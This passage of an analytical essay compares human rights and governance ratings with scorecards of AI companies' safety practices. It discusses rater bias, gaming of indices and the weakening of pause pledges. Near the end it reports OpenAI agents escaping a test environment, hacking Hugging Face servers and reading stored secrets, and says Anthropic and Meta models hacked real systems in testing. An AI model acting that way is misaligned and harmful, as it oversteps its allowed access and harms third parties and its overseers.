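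Bollen and Paxton tested for hostility to communism, which during the Cold War was hard to distinguish from loyalty to Washington. Their method also can't detect a slant that all three judges shared.

Steiner, in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices* (2016), tested directly whether raters' loyalties affect their scores. He checked whether the gaps between Freedom House's scores and those of several other democracy indices followed countries' relations with the United States. For the years before 1988, he found strong and consistent evidence that Freedom House favoured countries friendly to the United States. The evidence after 1989 was less consistent but still suggested some bias, and most of his data for this later period end in 2000.

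Such a pattern could arise without bias. Freedom House may measure democracy better than its rivals, and the United States may prefer democratic friends, in which case those friends deserved their higher scores. Steiner considers this very implausible because the pattern appeared when Freedom House was compared with several other indices and when friendship was measured in several ways. He is probably right about the Cold War years.

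Bush (2017), in *The Politics of Rating Freedom*, also found that between 1972 and 2004, countries aligned with the United States did better with Freedom House than with Polity, an index that academics often use. She argues that Americans trusted Freedom House's ratings because they shared its idea of democracy, which stresses individual rights and limited government. If so, that definition may explain part of the gap, since a country with strong individual rights could score well with Freedom House and have good relations with the United States without the raters favouring it.

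Royce extended the comparison to 2018 and tried to measure the size of the bias, which he says neither Steiner nor Bush had done directly. Across 2,864 cases, each covering one country in one year, he estimates that American attitudes affected Freedom House's scores 62% as much as the actual type of government did, rising to 84% for 2014 to 2018. These estimates deserve caution because Royce measured the type of government with only two items from Polity, so a low score for a country with competitive elections but corrupt courts could be mistaken for bias. He rejected V-Dem as a benchmark partly because it rates Qatar above Russia. He also works at a university in Moscow, and the Russian authorities have declared Freedom House an "undesirable organization", so readers have reason to wonder about his interests too.

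Freedom House says in its *FAQ* that it vets analysts for political bias and asks them to tie every change in a score to events of that year, before the usual review meetings. The latest edition involved 134 analysts and 28 advisers. Freedom House derives its questions from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

This is far better than one man's hunches, but it doesn't rule out a shared slant, because Freedom House chooses the analysts and its staff are responsible for the final decisions. Some recent scores are better evidence of independence. For 2025, Freedom House lowered the United States' score by three points to 81 out of 100, its lowest since that scale began. It lowered El Salvador's by five, one of the largest falls anywhere, although El Salvador was helping the Trump administration with deportations and the State Department had found no significant abuses there the year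 before. A rater that simply followed Washington would have done the opposite. Still, two scores can't replace a good statistical test of the years since 2000.

### A test for any rater

Steiner's study and the earlier work on the State Department's reports use the same basic test. The researcher identifies in advance which cases a rater has a reason to favour, and finds another rater who lacks that reason. The researcher then checks whether the gap between their scores for the same cases is larger for the favoured ones. A gap of the same size everywhere would show only that one rater is more generous.

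The test is most convincing when the interest appears or disappears at a known time, as when an American ally took a seat on the Security Council. It is least convincing when the raters define their subject differently or the second rater has a bias of his own, as Banks did. Bush and Platas (2025), in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, found that experts usually rate their own country's democracy more favourably than foreign experts do. The local experts may be loyal or better informed, and the gap in ratings alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

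### The Future of Life Institute's own causes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies partly on a cause it campaigns for. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. One item in FLI's AI Safety Index is whether each company endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company answered FLI's survey.

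Both items are in the information sharing domain. The first doesn't belong there, since a company could fully describe its plans for superintelligence and still refuse to endorse a ban. Answering a survey is at least a kind of disclosure, but a company that published the same facts on its website would be just as open.

Reviewers choose their own weights, so outsiders can only estimate how much the two items matter. If reviewers weight all ten items in the domain equally, these two make up a fifth of the domain grade and a thirtieth of the overall grade. Going from an F to an A on both would then raise a company's overall score by 0.2 × 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.13. The gain would be zero if every reviewer ignored both items, and 0.33, or about one step on the letter scale, if every reviewer gave them half the domain's weight.

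Even if all items had equal weight, a single item could affect close results, because each would be worth up to 0.07. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, so if reviewers gave it an F for not endorsing the statement, endorsing it could have earned the company a C+. Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so the survey item could account for their order. But it can't explain much of the 1.25-point gap between the average scores of companies that answered and those that didn't.

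FLI's choice of domains probably matters more. It gives existential safety a sixth of the overall grade, and acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover companies' strategies for existential risk. Without that domain, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from C+ to B- and OpenAI's from C to C+, while Google DeepMind's would stay at C. Someone who thinks existential risk is speculative will find FLI's grades too harsh even if every reviewer is fair. Bush makes a similar point about Freedom House, whose ratings depend on its idea of democracy.

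FLI's campaign gives it a reason to welcome low grades for the whole industry, because they make limits on AI look more urgent. FLI might also favour companies that support regulation. Its financial ties could bias it in other ways. Its largest donor has been Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round that year. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million in 2015. Anthropic came first in the index and xAI failed, so Musk's donation doesn't seem to have helped xAI's grade.

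A rough version of the test is possible for four companies. The study of the White House commitments, by a separate team, ranked OpenAI first, followed by Anthropic, Google and Meta. FLI's order is the same except that Anthropic comes first. OpenAI and Anthropic were one yes-or-no indicator apart in the White House study, with 25 and 24 out of 30. The similar rankings are mildly reassuring about FLI's order, although the two projects measured different things. They don't show whether FLI's grades are too low overall, because there is no common scale for converting percentages of promises kept into letter grades.

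SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also rank Anthropic first, but their agreement with FLI is weaker evidence than it seems. FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. FLI's reviewers did their own grading, but they relied partly on the same material.

### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI has a more direct tie to one of the companies it rates. It helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, write its safety framework. SaferAI disclosed this. It ranked G42 third of twelve companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

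G42 scored 24%, three points ahead of Meta. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, SaferAI's researchers would have had to raise about eight of G42's marks from 25% to 50% to create that lead. On one criterion, having an executive in charge of risk, Stelling and colleagues gave G42 25%, the same as Cohere and Microsoft, because all three mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. That mark shows no sign of favouritism, but it covers only one of the 65 criteria.

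Outsiders can check the rest, because SaferAI published its reasons for every mark. Suppose a second team scored all twelve frameworks with SaferAI's criteria and gave G42 19%, five points less than SaferAI did. If that team also scored the other companies one point lower on average, four points of the gap would be specific to G42. Subtracting those four points from SaferAI's score would put G42 at 20%, level with Google DeepMind and behind Meta.

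Rescoring wouldn't settle everything, however, because SaferAI may have advised G42 to include the things that SaferAI considers important and also gives marks for. G42 would then deserve its marks under SaferAI's criteria but might do worse under someone else's. The second team would need to use its own criteria to detect that advantage. The advice may also have improved G42's framework, in which case a high score is correct.

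### Expertise and independence

The seven reviewers who grade the companies are not FLI staff, and FLI says it selected them for expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". But some reviewers evidently have opinions about AI. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI.

Qualified reviewers with no opinions would be hard to find, since anyone who can judge a plan for controlling superhuman AI has probably thought about whether such AI is dangerous. FLI is also open about its aims. Amnesty's researchers oppose torture, and few people think this disqualifies them from documenting it. It would be more worrying if they overlooked torture in countries they liked. For the same reason, a reviewer's general concern about AI is less troubling than a stake in one of the companies.

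A panel whose members share a concern may agree on grades that other competent people would find too harsh. Specialists in aviation safety or financial auditing could judge many of the indicators without having taken sides on superintelligence. A panel of these specialists could grade the same companies using the evidence FLI has published.

Declaring an interest tells readers where bias might be, but they need comparable scores to find out whether it is there.

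| Information | Public? | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's work for G42 | Yes | Decide which company's marks to check first |
| SaferAI's reasons for each mark | Yes | Test whether another scorer would give G42 less |
| FLI's evidence sheets | Yes | Test whether a different panel would give other grades |
| FLI reviewers' names and careers | Yes | Identify possible interests, but not link them to grades |
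| Each FLI reviewer's grades | No | Test whether reviewers with a particular tie favour some companies |

FLI has a good reason to keep individual grades confidential, because raters can come under pressure, as World Bank staff did over a ranking of countries' business rules. It could still check for bias by giving an outside statistician the grades and a list of each reviewer's ties. The statistician would publish only whether the grades correlated with the ties. With seven reviewers and nine companies, this could probably detect only a large bias.

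## Do the rated improve, or learn to raise the score?

Raters usually hope that publishing a score will change what governments or companies do. Some of the best evidence that scores can do this comes from a ranking of governments' efforts against human trafficking. But governments have also learned to raise their scores without treating people any better, a practice known as gaming. AI companies have some of the same opportunities to game their scores.

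### Rankings that changed laws

The US State Department has published a Trafficking in Persons Report every year since 2001. The department places each country in Tier 1 (the best), Tier 2 or Tier 3, and in 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. Kelley and Simmons tested in *Politics by Number* whether these ratings led countries to criminalize all forms of trafficking.

Fewer than 10% of countries had such laws when the reports began, and about 70% had them roughly a decade later. A UN treaty adopted in 2000 also required its members to pass them, so the increase alone proves little about the reports' effect. But the first report covered only 79 countries, so Kelley and Simmons could compare countries in the report with those not yet included. They used data for 2000 to 2011 and allowed for treaty ratification, civil liberties, the share of women in parliament and how many countries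 in the region already had a law.

In any given year, countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to criminalise trafficking as countries outside it. If a country outside the report had a 5% chance of passing a law that year, a similar country in it would have had an almost 20% chance. The margin of error around the lower estimate runs from about 1.9 to 7 times, so the effect could be much smaller or larger.

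| Rating | Likelihood of criminalising trafficking, compared with an unlisted country |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

A country's first fall to the watch list or below roughly doubled its chance of passing a law in the third year afterwards. American aid had little effect on its own.

Kelley and Simmons found little sign that the State Department had simply listed countries that were about to act anyway. The department mostly left countries out because it lacked information or knew of few cases, and the countries it criticised tended to be more corrupt and less free, which should have made them slower to legislate. The results also held without the European Union's members, which had their own obligations to pass such laws. This is good evidence that the report changed laws, but not that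 fewer people were trafficked. Kelley and Simmons also acknowledge that their statistics can't definitively establish that the report caused the legal changes.

Kelley and Simmons describe three ways a rating can put pressure on a government. Local campaigners and newspapers can use it, as the Honduran paper *El Heraldo* did when it called for better policies after a Tier 2 rating in 2004. A rating can embarrass the officials responsible or give them something to boast about. Pakistan's interior ministry publicly credited its own minister when the country moved off the watch list. Investors, lenders and aid agencies may act on a rating, or governments may fear that they will.

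In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested whether a country's rank on the World Bank's Doing Business index affects investors. The index ranked countries by how cheap and easy their rules made it to run a firm. The researchers gave 150 American investment professionals four economic facts about an unnamed country. They told one group that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, told a second that it ranked 130th, and gave a third no rank. All the participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to recommend investing there.

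Compared with a rank of 130, the country did 1.1 points better with a rank of 30 and about 1.0 points better with no rank. A bad rank therefore seems to hurt a country more than a good one helps it. The effect on real investments is probably smaller, because investors would know much more about the country.

### Criticism that didn't stop torture

A government can pass a law quickly and in public. Stopping the police from torturing people is much harder, and public criticism has a worse record of achieving it.

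Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* studied 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She recorded whether each country had drawn criticism in a given year from Amnesty International, from *Newsweek* or *The Economist*, and from the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then looked at its later CIRI scores for physical abuse and Freedom House scores for political rights.

Political rights often improved after criticism, most clearly about three years later, but physical abuse did not decline. Each extra source of criticism was associated with a 0.055-point rise in abuse the following year on CIRI's scale from 0 to 8 (reversed so that higher is worse), which is too small to distinguish from no change. Torture and disappearances, taken separately, rose by small but statistically significant amounts, and overall abuse was still about 0.2 points higher five years later.

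Hafner-Burton suggests two explanations. Leaders may find it easier to hold an election or pass a law than to control every police officer and prison guard. Some may also use violence to cancel out the reforms they make under pressure. Robert Mugabe, for example, held an election in Zimbabwe in 2008, but his supporters beat and tortured the opposition until its candidate withdrew.

She notes that abuse followed the criticism, but that the criticism didn't necessarily cause it. Campaigners may choose countries where abuse is already getting worse. A campaign could also bring in more investigators, who then find more torture. Part of the apparent increase may therefore come from the kind of drift in monitoring that Fariss describes.

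Other studies disagree about how well criticism works. openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming* uses data on the activities of more than 400 human rights organisations and finds that public criticism influences governments only under the right conditions. CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective* describes research by Rochelle Terman, who found that criticism from abroad often makes conduct worse. Snyder (2019) thinks the evidence gives "at best tenuous support" for relying on shame.

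Most of this research asks whether governments stop abuses they have already begun. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* reasonably objects that the threat of exposure may prevent other abuses from starting. A torture campaign that a government decided against for fear of publicity won't appear in the data.

### Reforms on paper

The simplest way to game an index is to change the rule it measures and little else. Doing Business was an easy target because it scored mostly laws and official procedures. It was also very influential. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that other well-known indices were using Doing Business data by the time it covered 190 countries.

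More than fifty governments had committees that used the World Bank's indicators to plan reforms. In February 2008, Albania asked the Bank to review a draft law on protecting investors, and it passed the law a month later. Doshi and colleagues compared countries with and without such committees.

| | With a committee | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank, 2007 to 2014 | up 11 places | down 13 places |
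| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The last row suggests that the committees chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. Those reforms may also have been better ones, and Doshi and colleagues take no position on their quality. But they cite a comparison of the official rules with the World Bank's own surveys of firms, which found that the rules had little to do with what firms experienced. Some firms in countries that ranked badly for construction permits got permits faster than firms in countries that ranked well.

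Publishing a full ranking in 2006 seems to have sped up reform only slightly. After allowing for the existing trend, Doshi and colleagues' estimates imply that the number of steps needed to start a business immediately fell by about 2% and the cost by about 5%. Both results were only marginally significant, and the number of days it took did not clearly change.

Safety frameworks give AI companies a similar opportunity. A company can satisfy anyone who only checks whether a framework exists by publishing one too vague to rule anything out. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Several promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them.

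This doesn't prove gaming, because nobody knows exactly which safeguards a future model will need, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some flexibility may be practical. In some cases, a company could settle the question by publishing what it did each time a "may" clause in its framework applied. If it never acted, the clause probably meant very little.

Four of the nine items in the Future of Life Institute's current harms domain are sets of safety benchmarks, where a developer could also raise its score with little effort by training its model on similar questions. Nobody seems to have shown that any of the nine companies did this to improve its grade. A rater could check by writing new questions of the same kind. If a model refused 95% of the harmful requests in the published test but only 70% of the new ones, its published score would overstate how often it usually refuses such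 requests.

### Abuse that leaves no marks

Governments can also replace an abuse that monitors notice with one they tend to miss. In *Torture and Democracy*, Rejali (2008) traced the origins of modern torture techniques and distinguished scarring methods, such as clamps that break a prisoner's legs, from "clean" ones that leave few marks. He reported that nobody had recorded the use of a leg clamp for over forty years, but clean methods such as electric shocks and near-drowning had spread around the world.

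Rejali attributes much of this change to democracy and human rights monitoring. He says police and soldiers in the United States, Britain and France learned early that a scarred prisoner could cause a scandal, and turned to electricity, ice, noise and stress positions. Dictatorships followed after the Second World War. In *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (Harper's, 2008), he says that rulers allied with the United States realised their legitimacy and foreign aid depended on looking clean. Prisoners without marks also have trouble getting anyone to believe them.

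Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018), in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, tested a related idea using Amnesty's allegations of scarring and clean torture. Countries with powerful courts had more clean torture, which fits the theory that leaders hide abuse when a judge might hold them responsible. Countries with contested elections had more scarring torture, perhaps because voters mind less when the victims are people they fear. The model allowed for cases that Amnesty never heard about, but nobody can directly check an estimate of hidden torture.

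The same thing happens with killings. In a disappearance, state agents abduct and secretly kill someone, leaving no body, so the government can deny everything. *Forced disappearances are on the rise*, an article in The Conversation, summarises a study by Payne and Abouharb, which found that governments that had joined the UN's covenant on civil and political rights were more likely than others to switch from open killings to disappearances. The covenant brings closer scrutiny, which makes an obvious killing more damaging to the government.

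A switch like this can improve a government's score. Suppose soldiers openly kill sixty people in one year. Under CIRI's rules, the country gets a 0 for killing and a 2 for disappearance, for a total of 2 out of 4. The next year, the soldiers abduct sixty people and kill them in secret, and monitors learn of only twenty abductions. The country now gets a 2 for killing and a 1 for disappearance. Its total rises to 3, although the soldiers killed the same number of people.

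When the UN's human rights bodies have condemned a government for a particular kind of physical abuse, that abuse has tended to decline while others increased. A researcher who looked only at the condemned abuse would judge the condemnation a success.

The closest equivalent in AI is probably the use of models inside the companies that build them. Many safety checks apply before a model's public release, so a company can delay them by keeping the model internal. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it has let outsiders finish testing a model only after broad internal use. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, does require large developers' frameworks to cover internal use. A company could have many other reasons to keep a model internal, including security and cost, and there is no good evidence that any has done so to protect its grade. But raters who look only at released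 models would miss it if one did.

### Controlling the evidence

Amnesty and the State Department depend heavily on local rights groups to document abuses, so a government can weaken their reporting by targeting those groups. Some governments have cut the groups off from foreign money, arrested their staff or stopped them from travelling. Monitors then have less to report, and under the PTS's benefit-of-the-doubt rule, the lack of reported abuse counts in the government's favour.

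AI companies rarely need to silence anyone, because they hold most of the evidence themselves. Withholding evidence raises a company's grade only when it hides failures, and secrecy about safeguards tends to lower the grade. A company that wanted the best possible grade would therefore publish everything flattering and withhold the rest.

A few known cases fit that description, including xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card and Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Neither shows that the company was thinking about its grade. xAI may have been in a hurry, and companies used such agreements long before anyone rated their safety.

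### Pressing the rater

Governments that wanted a better Doing Business rank could also try to influence the World Bank. Doubts about the index became public in January 2018, when Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist, said the Bank had manipulated the rankings to undermine Chile's socialist government. He then withdrew the claim. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa thought a conspiracy unlikely but considered the numbers no more credible than the accusation.

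In August 2020 the Bank suspended the index because of irregular changes to the data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. Its review that December found problems with four countries' data. China's rank in the 2018 edition should have been 85th instead of 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have been 63rd instead of 62nd and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th, and the corrections didn't change the United Arab Emirates' rank.

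A few altered numbers put China seven places higher. Countries with reform committees gained about one place per reform, so China would have needed roughly seven reforms to gain as much.

The Bank's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, published in September 2021, said aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had pressed staff to improve China's position. The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time and wanted China's support. Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, denied doing anything improper, and the Fund's board kept her on after its own review.

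The Bank had a second conflict of interest, because it sold advice to some of the governments it ranked. WilmerHale linked the changes in Saudi Arabia's data partly to the country's importance as a paying client. A panel of outside academics told the Bank to stop selling governments advice on how to improve their scores. The Bank closed Doing Business in September 2021.

Its successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered fifty economies. The Bank now asks firms about their experience as well as asking experts about the law, and it scores public services alongside regulations. It publishes the underlying data so that others can recalculate the results, and it gives separate scores with no overall rank.

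Asking firms makes it harder for a government to gain from a reform that exists only on paper. In 2005, Bank staff had defended the overall rank as a way to create pressure for reform, since "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". With that rank dropped, a president has no single position to promise voters and less reason to pressure the Bank, but perhaps also less reason to reform.

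AI raters have faced milder pressure, as far as outsiders know. SaferAI helped G42 write its safety framework and later scored it, which resembles the Bank's advisory work. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI demanded documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it. One was The Midas Project, which publishes the Seoul Commitment Tracker. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Such demands can be expensive for a small group to answer, but there is no evidence that these ones changed a grade.

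Mistral took the ordinary route of complaining in public, telling Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. Mistral may be right, and a rater that ignored every complaint would repeat its mistakes. Anyone can read a public complaint, which makes it very different from a private call to the people who calculate the scores.

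### The retreat from promises to pause

Since raters began grading AI companies, the clearest change in the companies' commitments has been for the worse. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier position | Later change |
|---|---|---|
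| Anthropic | From 2023, it would pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place | In February 2026, it replaced this with a conditional consideration of delay |
| OpenAI | From December 2023, it would not develop a model further if the risk after safeguards was "critical" | In April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
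| Google DeepMind | From May 2024, it would put development or deployment on hold, or add other protocols, if safeguards weren't ready | In February 2025, it said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| Meta | From February 2025, it would stop developing a model with a "critical" risk that it couldn't reduce | FLI lists it among the four companies that have since weakened their pledges |

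Anthropic mainly argued that the world wouldn't be safer if it alone stopped. It said that if the most careful company paused, less careful ones would catch up and set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Google DeepMind argued similarly that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every company with dangerous models adopts them.

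OpenAI said it would lower its requirements only after confirming that the risks had changed, publicly announcing the adjustment, and judging that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning seems to be that holding a model back achieves little once an equally dangerous one is available elsewhere.

Meta's reasons are harder to judge. FLI recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse their changes, but its recommendations for Meta are mainly about whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits.

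The companies' argument has some merit. If two models are equally capable and thieves can already download one of them, guarding the other protects people less than it otherwise would. But a promise to pause matters most when a company has competitors, because a company with no rivals could slow down without a promise.

Conditions that refer to rivals can also lower everyone's standards. Suppose three companies' safeguards would score 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the first two companies promise only to stay ahead of the weakest. Both could drop to 4 without breaking that promise. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would limit such a drop, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the risk had increased. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

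In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None of the three companies promised to go first or defined what would trigger a pause. If governments could arrange such an agreement, it might be much more useful than one company's pledge, but until then it requires nothing of any company.

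### When promising less pays

Rating companies by the share of promises they keep gives them a reason to make fewer promises. Suppose one company makes ten promises and keeps eight, for a score of 80%. A second makes four easy promises and keeps them all, for 100%. The first company can reach 100% by withdrawing the two promises it broke, without doing any more safety work.

In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on the same thirty items, so a company couldn't improve its score by deleting one. A company can escape the Seoul Commitment Tracker, however, by never signing the commitments. SaferAI gives companies credit for written promises whether or not they keep them, so a company can raise its score by promising too much.

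Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in the draft of xAI's framework, and the final version left those thresholds out. A rater who checked only whether xAI was following the final version would have found no broken threshold, so the timing of a rating matters. The order of events looks bad for xAI, but it doesn't show why the company removed the thresholds. xAI may have decided that they measured the wrong thing.

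Laws can create the same incentive. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to let outsiders test every model before release breaks the law if it skips a test. A cautious lawyer will prefer a promise to "consider" outside testing, because a violation would be much harder to catch.

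The law limits this in two ways. It lists subjects that a framework must address, so a company can't leave out the difficult ones. A company that makes an important change must also publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days, so the public can at least see when a framework has been weakened. But the law mostly lets the company decide how strict its thresholds and safeguards are.

The fine itself is small. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies may worry more about the publicity, or about someone using the violation against them in another lawsuit.

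The European Union's code of practice is a partial remedy, because companies that sign it must supply frameworks that meet specified criteria. A company can gain less by writing itself an easy framework when the law specifies more of what the framework must contain.

### Ratings, rivals or the law?

Ratings don't explain the weaker pause commitments well. FLI's reviewers criticised the changes, so a company that cared only about its grade should have kept its pledge. But the penalty was small, since neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's grade for safety frameworks fell in the same edition. Even a one-step drop on FLI's scale would probably not have persuaded a company to keep its pledge if it expected a pause to cost it billions.

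SB 53 doesn't explain the earliest changes either. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions in February and April 2025, and California's governor didn't sign the law until that September. It could have influenced Anthropic, which dropped its pledge less than two months after the law took effect, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason.

Competition is the explanation that best fits the evidence. The companies themselves mention rivals, and they made the changes while several companies were racing to build more capable models. Companies do have an interest in blaming competitors, since that sounds better than admitting they want revenue, but wanting revenue is also part of competition.

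Timing probably mattered as well. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability is easy to make when that level seems years away. According to the Future of Life Institute, models in early 2026 passed thresholds beyond which the companies themselves considered release too dangerous without strong restrictions. The promises were about to constrain the companies, much as a treaty against torture constrains a government once somebody can enforce it.

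The law better explains another change in the same period. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. FLI's reviewers still found that some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. The deadlines seem to have produced longer documents more reliably than firmer commitments.

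### Have companies improved because of a scorecard?

In the best-documented case, companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each for the second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They disclosed it in reports written for the index, so they probably would not have published all of it otherwise. As with the trafficking laws, the rating was quickly followed by a change that was easy to make and easy for raters to check.

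Evidence that a scorecard has made a company's models safer is much weaker. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also said that more than half of them now answer it, after very little interest at first. He is in a position to hear about such discussions, but he has an interest in saying that the index works, and answering a survey isn't a safety practice.

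Meta is the most promising example among FLI's nine companies. It rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, and FLI credited it with a more detailed framework and with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. Meta may have been responding to its poor December grade. It may also have been preparing for the new laws, or it may have risen mainly because it answered the survey this time.

Kelley and Simmons could separate such explanations because they had data on well over a hundred countries, many of which the first trafficking report didn't cover. Nine companies are too few for that. A researcher could instead compare the practices that FLI grades, such as whistleblowing policies, with similar ones that it doesn't grade. If companies improved faster on the graded practices after each edition, the index would probably be part of the reason. The researcher would then have to check whether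 employees with concerns were any safer, or whether the company had only written a better policy.

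## Where does the comparison between states and AI companies fail?

The PTS has scored about 200 countries and territories over almost fifty years. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has graded at most nine companies, over four editions. Some methods that human rights scholars rely on don't work with so few scores.

### Counting the unknowns

A drift model like Fariss's has to estimate new cut-points every year. For 2024, PTS coders scored 198 State Department reports on five levels, which would give the model about fifty scores for each of that year's four cut-points. FLI's scale has thirteen possible grades, from A+ to F, and therefore twelve cut-points, but a single domain in the latest edition provides only nine scores for estimating all twelve.

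Pooling the whole index doesn't help enough. The four editions graded six, seven, eight and nine companies in six domains each, for a total of 180 grades.

| What the model would have to estimate | Number |
|---|---|
| Each company's real level in each edition | 30 |
| Cut-points (12 for each of 6 domains in 4 editions) | 288 |
| How closely each domain follows the real level | 6 |
| **Total** | **324** |

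A researcher can't get 324 numbers out of 180 grades without assuming most of the answer.

A much simpler model would use only the 30 overall scores and assume that each panel was equally strict with every company:

score = company's real level + panel's leniency.

If the first edition serves as the standard, the model has to estimate 33 unknowns (30 real levels and three leniencies) from 30 scores. A fall of 0.1 in every score could mean that the companies got worse or that the panel got stricter, and the model can't distinguish the two. Grading more companies wouldn't fix this, because each new score adds another real level to estimate. Fariss had thousands of scores and still needed his records of massacres.

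An invented company, graded by the panels in all four editions, would have been a better anchor than the assumption that the industry's average conduct never changes. Under that assumption, every fall in the average would count as stricter grading, and the index could never show the industry getting worse. The invented company would have added four scores and only one unknown, for 34 of each. The model could then be solved, but with no spare scores for estimating random error, one reviewer's odd grade would look like drift. A second invented company would bring the count to 38 scores and 35 unknowns, leaving only three spare scores.

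Mistakes also matter more when only a few companies are rated. A researcher who uses thousands of PTS scores to study foreign aid can tolerate a careless one because it barely affects the average. FLI's readers mostly want to know about particular companies, so a mistake about OpenAI matters to them. Independent double coding is therefore more important for AI scorecards than for the rights indices, and it takes less work because there are only nine files to read.

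### No catastrophes to check against

A PTS coder judges what a government's agents did last year, while an FLI reviewer who grades existential safety has to judge whether a company's plans would control a system that nobody has built yet. If two reviewers disagree about such a plan, there may be no evidence that could settle it, whereas coders who disagree about Kestria can go back to the report. Personal opinion therefore matters more in the reviewers' grades than in human rights coding.

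Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. They doubt that AI companies can rely on this, because some harms could be irreversible and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. Raters have the same problem, since they can't check whether low grades predict catastrophes unless catastrophes happen.

Less terrible incidents that happen after the grades might serve instead. In July 2026, a few weeks after FLI stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.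 Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

Those three companies rank first, second and fourth in FLI's index. They probably have more recorded incidents because this kind of accident requires a very capable model and is counted only if the company looks for it and discloses it. As with torture allegations in Sweden, the count depends partly on openness. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the index has the order nearly reversed. Later incidents are a poor test of a rating unless the rater can allow for both capability and disclosure. Near misses have the same weakness, although they are more common than disasters.

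Deliberate attacks by outsiders are a fairer test because every company faces the same ones. FLI's evidence includes results for seven of the nine companies from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents resist malicious instructions.

| Company | FLI score, July 2026 | Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 44.5 | 0.86 |
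| OpenAI | 2.28 | 41.5 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 68.0 | 0.77 (should be 0.81 to 0.85) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 75.8 | 0.94 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 90.1 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 90.90 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 90.91 | 0.40 |

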